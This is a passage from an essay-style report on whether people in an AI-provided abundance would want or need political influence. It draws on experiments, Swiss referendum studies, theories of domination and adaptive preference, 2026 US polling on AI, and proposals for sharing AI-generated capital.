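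| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: not being subject to another person's decision | −1.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Power: deciding for another person or affecting their payoff | +5.9 points | −9.5 points |
| Self-reliance: carrying out one's own decision | +36.5 points | +40.9 points |

Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. The program chose its effort at random, so we can't infer from the experiment how people treat a capable AI system. Ferreira and colleagues note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design in 2017, found a wish for independence but also found no wish for power.

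People can carry out their own decisions in a workshop or a garden, but at a polling station they cast only one ballot among many. These experiments are therefore good evidence that people value personal control, but poor evidence that they would fight for a vote. The experiments come closest to collective control when a team has the right to decide. Teams that agree easily put almost no intrinsic value on that right, while teams that quarrel put a very high value on it, perhaps because people who have just won an argument hate to see a stranger make the decision instead.

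The sums were also tiny, with 36.5 points worth about 90 cents in France. Nobody knows whether people would give up 17% of a comfortable income to keep control of decisions that an AI system would make better.

### Restrictions that look final

People who never asked for a freedom may want it badly once someone tries to take it away. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in 1966. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues asked students to rate some records and promised to let them choose one as a gift. Students who learned that their third-ranked record would not be available tended to rate it higher than before.

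People feel reactance only if they believed they had the freedom they lost. It would therefore trouble the generation that handed over power more than its grandchildren, and the same is true of the lost hopes behind Hirschman's tunnel effect.

Reactance also depends on whether the loss looks final. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) examines why some studies found that people resist restrictions and others found that people come to approve of them. In one experiment, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower them and would certainly do so, while others read that it probably would, but that officials might still vote the change down. Compared with participants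 who had read about no decision, those who thought the change was certain liked it more, and those who thought it might still be voted down liked it less.

Laurin's explanation is that fighting a restriction one can't change is pointless, so people do better to stop wanting what they have lost. Resignation would then become very like contentment, and it would be hard to tell them apart using the two tests in the first section. This also gives a ruler a reason to make an arrangement look permanent as early as possible. Offering a referendum on the arrangement, one of the tests suggested in that section, might create some of the demand it was meant to measure.

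Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally busy to think about it. An administration that makes some requests hard to submit, without ever announcing a prohibition, might therefore meet very little reactance.

The students who read about speed limits had little at stake, and many people in history have fought rules that looked permanent, as colonial rule did to most of its subjects in 1900. But the laboratory result agrees with Runciman's condition of feasibility, which he reached by a very different method.

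### Swiss referendums and happiness

If people value making collective decisions for its own sake, they might be happier where they make more of them. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its 26 cantons share a federal government and a similar standard of living but differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or on public spending.

In a 2000 article, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored direct democracy in each Swiss canton from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with the life satisfaction reported by about 6,000 residents. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who gave the highest rating. Geneva scored 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft 5.69, so the predicted difference between them is about 11 percentage points.

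Frey and Stutzer checked whether referendums make people happier simply by producing better policies, which would not show that people want a say. They compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but can't vote. The foreign residents gained much less happiness than citizens did from living in a canton with strong direct democracy. Frey and Stutzer concluded that most of the benefit came from having the right to take part, which they called procedural utility.

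Later studies have cast doubt on the result. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy, and their residents tend to report lower satisfaction, possibly for reasons unrelated to referendums. In 2008 David Dorn and colleagues used a newer and richer survey, took language into account, and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction. In 2012 Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter also found no robust effect on happiness, but they did find that people were more satisfied with democracy where citizens used their direct democratic rights more often. Switzerland has only 26 cantons and one big cultural division, so Swiss data may never settle the question.

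Even the original result concerned the right to vote rather than its use. Fewer than half of eligible Swiss citizens vote in a typical referendum. If they value the right at all, many of them seem to value being able to use it if they need to.

### Americans who would rather not be involved

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse made reserve control the centre of their account of American opinion. They used a 1998 national survey and focus groups to argue that most Americans don't want a bigger part in politics. In their view, most Americans dislike debate and compromise, care little about most policies, and would happily leave decisions to someone else.

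In the survey, 86% agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action. About 60% thought compromise is selling out one's principles. Nearly a third said government would run better if successful business people made the decisions, and about as many said the same of unelected, independent experts.

According to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, Americans ask for more involvement in government mainly because they think politicians are enriching themselves. They want to be able to step in, but would much prefer a government that never gave them reason to. This casts doubt on the expectation that a comfortable population will demand power. An AI system with no self-interest would be close to the decision-maker these Americans described, at least if they believed that neither it nor its owners were self-interested.

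Michael Neblo and colleagues replied in 2010 with *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* They suspected that people were rejecting politics as they knew it but might still want a better kind. When they reworded the survey statements to praise debate and compromise, most people agreed with those too, which suggests that the original answers were weaker evidence than they seemed. They then asked people whether they would join a policy discussion with their member of Congress, and held such sessions online. Interest was widespread, and often strongest among people who take little part in ordinary politics, such as the young and those on low incomes.

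Few people ever get to question a member of Congress in a small group, though, so willingness to attend one session doesn't show that people would keep coming every month for years. Both sides may be right about different people, or about the same people at different times. Either way, someone who stays away from politics hasn't necessarily agreed to lose the right to return. The Greeks mentioned earlier who liked the idea of rule by technocrats had a parliament that could dismiss the technocrats.

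### Handing decisions to AI systems

People already let AI systems make some decisions, and their willingness to do so is some evidence of how much control they insist on. In experiments that Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer published in 2022, people delegated more readily to an AI system than to another person, especially when they stood to lose money. This fits the finding of Ferreira and colleagues that power over others adds little to the value people place on making a decision, but it suggests that people care whether they depend on a person or an AI system.

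People may accept a system if they have even a little control over it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to rely on an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could change them by 10 percentile points or only 2. An administration could give everybody a similarly small amount of control and keep nearly all the rest.

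People do not want to delegate every task to machines. In a 2025 *Nature* study of dishonesty, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people report die rolls for money, in some cases through an AI system. Delegation increased dishonesty, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather do such a task themselves. The task took seconds, so delegating it saved little effort, and they might have answered differently about a longer task such as a tax return.

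In real conversations, people delegate more intimate decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of situational disempowerment from the first section, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe potential for disempowerment, with higher rates when people asked about relationships and ways of living. Some users had Claude write messages to their partners and sent them unchanged. Users tended to rate such conversations above average at the time, though some who acted on the advice later regretted it. This is one of the few direct signs that people may enjoy giving up control over even the most personal parts of their lives.

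People disagree about whether AI should make public decisions. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. About two-thirds of Spaniards were in favour, while about two-thirds of Britons were against. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 which tasks AI should have a role in, they favoured using it to forecast the weather and develop new medicines, but most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Neither group of respondents had to choose between systems they had lived under. The European answers may reflect contempt for politicians more than confidence in algorithms, and the American answers may change as people get used to relying on AI for other things.

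### Whether private life could be enough

A society of abundance could offer people many things to choose, master and share. Video games already do some of this. In 2006 Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski found that players enjoyed games more, and wanted to keep playing, when the games gave them a sense of autonomy and competence. Playing with others online also met the need for relatedness. AI systems could design a game, a language course or a mountain expedition around each person's abilities. If the wish for control consists only of these three needs, a good private life might satisfy it completely.

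Young American men offer a small, imperfect preview of how abundance might affect people. After 2000, those without degrees worked less and spent much more time on video games, and many lived with their parents. Yet the economist Erik Hurst noted that they reported being happier than young men had a few years earlier. Idleness can have the opposite effect on people who have lost their income, as it did in Marienthal. But nobody asked these men whether they wanted a larger say in how the country was run, and their games were fairly crude compared with what AI systems could provide.

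Other evidence suggests that having some control at work can make people want more of it elsewhere. In 2020 Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck published two field experiments with Chinese factory workers and American university staff, covering 1,924 people in 97 work groups. Randomly chosen groups held a 20-minute meeting each week for six weeks, in which the workers discussed their problems and goals while the supervisor stepped aside. A month later, these workers were less deferential to authority in general than workers whose meetings had gone on as usual. They were also more willing to take part in political, social and family decisions.

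The supervisors gave up very little control, and the meetings were about ordinary work. If having control in one part of life satisfied the need for it, the workers should have wanted less of it outside the factory. The measures were mostly of attitudes, so we don't know how many people acted on them, and an effect seen after one month might not last a year.

The kind of private life people lead may therefore matter more than how rich it is. A game that adapts to a single player can satisfy her need for autonomy without her having to persuade anybody. Members of a choir, football league or allotment society have to argue about rules and accept decisions they voted against. People whose pleasures are mostly solitary could plausibly live well and stay out of politics for decades, particularly if the arrangement looked permanent and nothing drew attention to it. People who run clubs together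 would be harder to keep out of politics, because sooner or later their club would want land that the administration had planned to use for something else.

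## Whether comfort without influence would be a loss

If most people did settle for a good private life, would they have lost anything? Writers who worry about disempowerment often treat the loss as obvious, so the argument that nothing is lost deserves full consideration.

### The case for acceptance

In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes him as someone who welcomes life under a superior machine. There is a serious argument for this wish, even though it sounds undignified.

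People already leave most matters to others. Anyone who drinks tap water relies on engineers she will never meet, and in most rich countries unelected central bankers set interest rates. Few people think their lives are worse because they don't manage the water supply themselves.

Influence also seems to be mainly a means to other things. Parents want a say over schools because they want good schools. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that results alone justify a political system, so people who lacked a vote under a reliably better government would have no complaint. Influence over collective decisions is also power over other people, and electorates have used it to support segregation and wars.

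Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, make a similar argument about jobs. They think it best to phase out work once machines produce enough, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. If work also provides social ties or political stability, they expect society to find better ways of providing them. Politics also takes work, so the same reasoning implies that people who dislike taking part in it should be the first to stop.

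An ordinary citizen would also give up very little influence. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Finally, children and pensioners live on what others produce, and many of them live very well.

Several of these points are weaker than they look. Water customers can complain, sue or vote out the council, so they have delegated a task without losing control of it. Children grow up, and until then courts can remove them from cruel parents. Pensioners have influence over politicians, who fear losing their votes.

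The point about the single vote would also justify letting a company buy control of a country. Suppose a company offers each of 30 million voters $100 for the permanent right to cast her ballot. Her vote would almost certainly never have decided anything, so each voter gains by selling. But if just over half accept, the company controls the country for about $1.5 billion, and everyone has to live with what it decides.

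The case for accepting comfort without influence therefore depends mostly on the claim that influence is only a means. Someone can reject the conclusion by arguing that people can't do without this means, or that influence also matters for other reasons.

### Comfort that somebody can withdraw

Even a person who cares only about comfort would have reason to want influence, as insurance against losing that comfort. If there is a 1% chance each year that those in charge stop providing it, the chance that they stop at least once in 50 years is about 39%. Governments in the Gulf and in Europe have cut benefits that people thought were safe, and a ruler with nothing to fear can't credibly promise never to do the same.

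One reply is that a constitution could guarantee the comfort, but courts cannot enforce such a guarantee alone. Germany's constitution protects human dignity and bars parliament from removing that protection by amendment. In 2010 its Constitutional Court held that dignity includes a right to a minimum standard of living, and ordered parliament to recalculate welfare benefits. A richer country could protect a much more generous payment in the same way. But judges have no army, and governments obey them largely because officials, parties and voters would oppose them if they didn't. Kuwait's constitution did not stop the emir from suspending parliament.

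Designers could instead make the guarantee technical by building AI systems that cannot harm the people they provide for. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a machine far more intelligent than its makers. He adds that fixing the machine's motives would make it more dangerous if its idea of people's interests were wrong. For example, a list of comforts fixed permanently in 1900 would have included coal deliveries but not antibiotics.

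Any guarantee also needs someone to enforce it. If the woman in the running example can sue the administration, win, and have the ruling obeyed, she has some influence after all. If only the system's builders can enforce the guarantee, she depends on them. So a person who cares only about comfort has a good reason to want some influence, unless she trusts whoever holds the power. But that reason supports only a veto over cuts to her payment.

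### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people lose something even if nobody ever cuts their payments. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts from the Roman contrast between a slave and a free person. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master keeps permitting it. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that someone else has the power to interfere in a person's choices more or less at will, even if they never use it.

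Pettit gives a modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to at election time. The worker can speak only while the employer is willing. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, he says that American colonists made the same complaint in the 1760s. The British Parliament had repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, while declaring its right to impose such taxes whenever it liked.

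Sparrow applies the argument to a benevolent AI system that is far more intelligent than people. He writes that the pets of kind owners are still pets. On Pettit's theory, people under another's power are free only if they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. People could not overthrow such a machine, so they would not be free even if it treated them kindly. Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks such a machine is really possible has strong reason to halt research that might produce it.

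But Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks that Pettit and his allies worry too much about what people could do with power they never use. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, because any person's neighbours could band together against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". Its example is a professor whose students could drive him from the room if they all decided to.

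Pettit replies that the students could gain power over the professor but don't have it yet, because none of them expects the others to join in, whereas the slave's master already has power and knows it. So the slave is dominated, however unlikely his master is to turn cruel, and the professor is not. By this standard the woman in the example is dominated too, because the administration that could stop her payment already exists and needs no one else's help to do it.

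Pettit's distinction explains who has power over whom, but not why power is bad when its holder will certainly never use it. Here he mostly relies on the reader to share his reaction to the slave. He could point to the effects on people's behaviour. He thinks citizens of a free society can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference, and Sparrow expects people to pander to a superior machine much as dogs work to please their owners. But Pettit also holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. Such people would have no reason to pander, and their loss, if it is one, would never affect how their lives feel.

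In Kolodny's rival theory, it matters a great deal who controls the AI systems. He objects to subordination, or ranking below another human being, and thinks it makes no sense to say that a person ranks below a collective body such as a state. If a few owners control the systems, the woman is subordinate to them. If no human does, it is hard to see whom she ranks below. Pettit would probably still consider the AI system her master. For him, an agent is anything that reliably pursues a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its picture of the world, and a capable AI system seems to fit that description. Rule by the owners is wrong under both theories, and their verdicts differ only when no human controls the systems.

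Luck accepts that a friendly AI system would dominate people, but doubts that this makes it a bad thing. He points out that a perfectly good God would dominate them as well, since they could neither control nor remove him. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore think that some domination is acceptable. (Not everyone hopes so. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he wanted there to be no God.)

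Luck also imagines a decadent humanity that decides to attack every civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A friendly AI system that people fully control lets them do it, while one with power over them intervenes. He thinks the future in which the AI intervenes is better, and infers that people should want to be free except where a dominating power would interfere for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over small children, and few people would want to abolish it.

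Luck's example works because the reader knows that the machine is right to interfere. People living under it would have to trust that it was, and Luck is not confident that a friendly AI system would deserve that trust. He does not deny that they would lose some freedom, but he argues that they might gain more.

### Lives that feel the same

The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought a person could lose something without her life feeling any different, and in 1974 he proposed a thought experiment, the experience machine, to show it. The machine would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and while connected they wouldn't know that none of it was real. If only experience matters, everyone should connect. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them.

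Most people refuse the experience machine, but their answers change a great deal with the wording. The table draws on Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

| Researchers | What they asked | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Would you connect? (Nozick's 1974 version) | 84% |
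| Hindriks and Douven | Would you connect? (a shorter version) | 71% |
| De Brigard | You are already connected, and your real life is in a maximum-security prison. Would you leave? | 13% |
| Weijers | A stranger has spent half his time connected. Should he connect for good? | 45% |
| Rowland | Two lives are equally pleasant, but only one is real. Which should a stranger choose? | over 90% |

The third row comes from only 24 students, and critics of Nozick often cite it without mentioning the prison. When Felipe De Brigard told other students nothing about their real lives, they split about evenly, which is still far from 84%. He concluded that people cling to whatever life they already have. *Experience machine experiments* mentions Basil Smith's more flattering explanation that people reasonably want to keep their existing relationships. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland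 2017) avoided the problem by asking about two equally pleasant lives a stranger could have. However, respondents could not answer that the lives were equally good, so the figure of over 90% may reflect many mild preferences.

These experiments show at most that experience isn't the only thing people value. They are a poor guide to how much people value influence, because the woman in the example isn't deceived, and her friends and garden are real. She is closer to someone who takes a pill that lifts her mood without changing what she sees. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered people such a pill in place of the machine, 53% accepted.

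A small change between two rounds of Weijers's survey is more relevant. In 2011 he told students that Boris, the stranger in the table, still made his own decisions inside the machine, and about 60% thought Boris should connect. In 2012 he told a new group that Boris would only feel that he was making decisions, and 55% thought he should connect. If the students had cared a lot about real control, support should have dropped further. The five-point difference could easily be chance, since one group had 124 students and the other about 77.

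A better thought experiment would vary only influence. Two countries have the same laws and the same standard of living. In one, votes decide the laws. In the other, an AI system discards the ballots and, by coincidence, always chooses what the voters would have chosen, and nobody ever finds out. Anyone who thinks people in the second country lack something believes that influence has value in itself. Many readers will believe this, but it is hard to say how much comfort they would give up for influence, and people who grew up without it might disagree.

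### Sour grapes

A defender of acceptance can answer all these objections by saying that the people affected are happy with the arrangement. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how they came to be happy with it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to describe an adaptive preference, a desire reduced to fit what a person can get. The fox doesn't notice the change, unlike a Stoic, who deliberately trains himself to want less, or someone who has tasted the grapes and disliked them. Elster thought the fox's preference would tend to reverse if the grapes came within reach, whereas a preference based on experience would not.

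The economist Amartya Sen often cited a survey that shows how far adaptation can go. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widowed people about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows in India were generally worse off. Sen thought the widows reported less ill health because they had learned to expect very little.

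This kind of adaptation can happen without anyone planning it, but Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that powerful people can also cause it by shaping what others want so that no dispute arises. He called this the third dimension of power.

A researcher needs a comparison case to detect a grievance that nobody expresses. Lukes used Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single powerful company, waited until 1962. Gary's residents presumably disliked the smoke as much as their neighbours did.

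Elster objected that Lukes was too quick to blame rulers for their subjects' resignation. Rulers benefit from that resignation, but they didn't necessarily cause it, since oppressed people can invent reasons to accept their lot without any help. People under an AI administration might likewise talk themselves out of wanting influence, even if nobody had tried to persuade them.

John Gaventa's first book on the Appalachian coal valley, published in 1980, made Lukes's idea more testable. If the valley's people were quiet because they were satisfied or culturally passive, a shift in power should have made little difference. If they were quiet because of the companies' power, they should have begun to object as soon as that power weakened or they gained resources of their own.

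Gaventa found the second pattern. Miners in the region rebelled in the early 1930s, when the coal companies were in trouble, and went quiet again after the companies and local officials crushed them. In the early 1970s, Gaventa and other students worked out how little property tax the landowning companies paid, and residents of five Tennessee counties used the figures to petition the state. The students may have helped create the grievance as well as reveal it, but the companies' taxes were in fact low.

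### When an observer may doubt what people say

Theories of this kind let an observer overrule what people say they want. A theorist who treats every contented answer as a symptom, as Marcuse came close to doing, can't learn anything by asking people whether they are content. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes pointed out in 2009 that the same reasoning would let others dismiss disabled people who say that their lives are good. Adapting can also be sensible. A man who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to love coaching has not been fooled, and it would be odd to discount his happiness.

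It seems fairer to believe people by default and to look for specific evidence against what they say. Three tests could supply some:

- **Informed choice:** people learn which decisions the administration makes, who benefits, and what citizens used to decide for themselves. Contentment that survives this deserves more weight than contentment that depends on not knowing.
- **Real alternatives:** people can have a binding say without losing any income or standing. Elster noted that if a person knows she is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it.
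- **Reaction to reversal:** people live under the other arrangement for a while and then choose between the two.

The last test needs careful design, because De Brigard's students seemed to prefer whatever they already had. *Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each proposed asking people whether they would leave the machine as well as whether they would enter it. Researchers could do the same with influence. Half the towns in a study would have a binding say for ten years and then go without it for ten, and the other half would go through the two periods in the reverse order. The percentages below are invented.

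| Want a say: towns that had it first | Want a say: towns that had it second | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | People value a say once they know both arrangements |
| 25% | 25% | People are content without one |
| 75% | 25% | People prefer whatever they had first |
| 25% | 75% | People prefer whatever they had last |

If the result matched the second row, it would be hard to argue that people had merely adapted. John Stuart Mill proposed much the same standard in 1861, when he argued that people who had experienced two pleasures should judge which was better.

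Even the first row would be open to argument. Ten years of assemblies might teach people to enjoy politics, as some people learn to enjoy opera, but someone who has never heard an opera isn't necessarily deprived. The results would also be misleading if people thought the final arrangement was already fixed, since Laurin and colleagues found that people tend to approve of restrictions that look certain. And the experiment can only be run before an irreversible transfer of power, while people can still take control back.

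## What people now ask of AI companies and governments

People still have leverage, and they could use it to ask for money, protection or a say in decisions. If being provided for quiets people, we would expect most to ask for money and protection. If comfort makes people want a say more, we would expect the better-off to be asking for one already. On the bargaining view, anyone who expects to lose their leverage should want binding guarantees now.

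What people demand now is weak evidence of what they would demand under material abundance, which has not arrived. Most American voters were still worried about the price of petrol and groceries in November 2026, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). The surveys below also cover only the United States.

### Anger at a boom

In his May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andy Hall imagines an economy that grows quickly while jobs disappear. In an ordinary slump the rich lose money too, and he thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt financiers as well as farmers. In jobless prosperity the rich would get much richer. Hall expects voters to be furious at being shut out, like the drivers in Hirschman's tunnel, and thinks they might stop the boom altogether.

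Hall's closest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which took most of a century to produce a stable political settlement. One of the movements he lists is Chartism, in which British working people campaigned for the vote from 1838. The Chartists demanded political rights, but many were desperately poor. Hall's forecast is also about people nobody has yet provided for, so it concerns an earlier stage than the one in which the woman in the running example lives.

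AI companies have offered to share the gains, but Hall doubts that this will work. He argues that the people who need a social contract have to fight for it. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers occupied factories and Senator Huey Long campaigned for something more radical. Hall compares the companies' proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. His argument is plausible for large national bargains, but governments sometimes hand out money before people force them to. Alaska's politicians created the oil dividend without a comparable revolt.

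Hall guesses that the backlash will start if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. Recent estimates suggest that each one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a two-point swing would have changed the result in 2024. He admits the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose because the economy was doing badly. Economists in a survey he cites expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, which might not be a large enough rise to start the backlash.

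Hall uses "backlash" to mean concrete demands for punitive policies. He expects calls for bans on AI in particular sectors, far heavier taxes, intervention against the largest companies, and a rule that automation requires workers' consent. Only the consent rule would directly give ordinary people a decision to make.

### A low priority and forty local victories

When Hall wrote, AI was not among the 20 issues that mattered most to Americans. In an April poll that let people name any issue, no more than 1% named AI as the most important.

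Later polls give different figures for how much AI matters to voters, but the figures are compatible because a voter can call ten issues very important and still have only one main reason for her vote. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote that autumn, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues. At an event after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

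People were much less indifferent when they could vote on something specific. In November 2026, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to requirements for approval.

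Some of these contests come close to the easy, binding vote suggested earlier as a test, but voters had several motives. Many worried about electricity bills and water. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and complained that nobody works in them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were less angry about anything specific AI had done than about a world "less and less in their control".

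A town could test whether opponents of a data centre mainly want compensation or control by offering residents free electricity in return for accepting it. If most opponents changed their minds, they had mainly wanted compensation. Either way, a local veto only lets residents block construction at one site. It gives them no power over what AI systems do, and the company can build elsewhere.

### Slower, regulated, or under whose control

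Surveys show broad support for restraint, but their questions measure different wishes. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers regulation, and The Verge Today's *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives* summarises an earlier Pew survey about control. The table paraphrases the questions.

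| Wish | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | Daily Sabah |
| Regulation | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Protection for workers | It is extremely or very important that the government provides this | About 80% | Daily Sabah |
| Human control | It is extremely or very important that the government ensures this | About 80% | Daily Sabah |
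| Personal control | They want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | The Verge Today |

Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development.

The answers about human control are the easiest to misread, because people who want it may not agree on who should have it. A system that obeys its owner and one that obeys a general are both under human control. Someone who worries about a machine escaping its makers may be happy to leave every decision to those makers, or to a regulator. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, voters disagreed about who should oversee AI. The largest group, 28%, chose the technology industry itself, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress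 and 11% the president.

Protection for workers is ambiguous too. It could mean keeping people in their jobs, retraining them or paying them after they lose their jobs. None of these questions included a choice between a larger payment and a binding vote, so the answers can't show how much money anyone would give up for a say.

More people appear to worry about jobs than about losing control. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 people, 72% agreed that AI will lead to fewer job opportunities, while 48% agreed with the statement "I worry about losing control over decisions that affect my life due to AI". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* likewise finds that, when made to choose, voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. It adds that the two concerns are linked for workers and business leaders,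 because people at work want to know who will decide what they do and who will benefit from it.

People who worry that AI will eliminate jobs may demand oversight if they also distrust business. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. Only 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and only 20% of adults under 30 do. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. People who expect harm from companies they distrust have a reason to want someone to control those companies, but they may not want to do it themselves.

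### Richer and poorer voters

If comfort affected these attitudes, richer and poorer voters should answer differently, and in some polls they do. The table combines the December 2025 poll with figures from Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* and *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

| View | Household income | Share in that group | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
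| Extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans (March 2026) | Under $50,000 | 59% | 52% |
| Favourable opinion of AI (April 2026) | $100,000 or more | 54% | 43% |
| AI will increase income inequality (December 2025) | Under $50,000 | 37% | 44% |
| AI will increase income inequality (December 2025) | $50,000 or more | 49% | 44% |

Richer voters like AI more, and poorer voters are more afraid that it will take control. This doesn't support the idea that comfort makes people more anxious about control, but it hardly shows that comfort pacifies them. Richer voters may like AI more because they benefit more from it at work, and they are more likely to expect it to widen inequality. Education also complicates the comparison, because college graduates in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* were at least 10 points more likely than other voters to call AI good for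 their jobs, their daily lives and society. Fearing that AI will take control is different from demanding a vote. Each poll had only about 1,000 respondents, so the figures for income groups are imprecise.

### Money and the right to decide

Proposals for sharing the wealth from AI give people different amounts of control over capital, meaning the companies, machines and buildings that produce income. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks them from least control to most: voluntary gifts from the owners, a universal basic income, a public wealth fund, and shares that belong to each citizen. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do people's work.) The table follows this ranking and adds two proposals about work.

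| Proposal | What people receive | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from owners | Whatever the owners choose to give | Nothing |
| Basic income | Regular cash | Nothing new; they keep their vote in elections |
| Public wealth fund | A dividend or public services | Indirectly, how the state uses its votes as a shareholder |
| Non-voting shares | Dividends | Nothing inside the company |
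| Voting shares | Dividends | Who sits on the board, and some major decisions |
| Equipment with a "kill switch" | Income from the equipment | Whether it runs |
| Shorter working week | Free time at the same pay | Nothing new |
| Worker consent | Possibly a job for longer | Whether the employer automates their work |

Voting shares offer less control than their place in the ranking suggests if millions of people hold them separately. If a government gave a fifth of an AI company to 200 million adults in equal parts, each would get a billionth of the votes, while a founder with 10% would have 100 million times as many. A public fund that voted the same 20% as a bloc could outvote the founder. Trammell and Ho similarly note that a democratically run fund might give citizens more influence than scattered shares would. But the fund would vote as the government wished, so citizens would first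 need control of the government.

The kill switch would give people something like the power to strike. Each citizen would own some equipment and could shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but they use it to show how far control could go. A person who switched off her machine would lose her own income and barely affect anyone else, so citizens would still have to organise, as strikers do.

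A government could instead pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that may not be enough. People might save too little, and the state might be able to manage the investments more cheaply. Widespread ownership could also protect everybody from a few very powerful owners, but someone deciding whether to buy a share would probably ignore the protection it gave her neighbours, so people would tend to buy too few. But Trammell and Ho doubt that payments must fail without the control that ownership gives, because rich taxpayers already support a legal system that makes each of them pay.

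The AI companies' own proposals are mostly about income and time. As Hall describes it, OpenAI's paper of April 2026 suggests a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a tax on robots. Anthropic's paper of October 2025 raises the possibility of sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and help for workers who lose their jobs to automation. A wealth fund could give the state votes in the companies, but none of these proposals gives citizens a direct say over AI.

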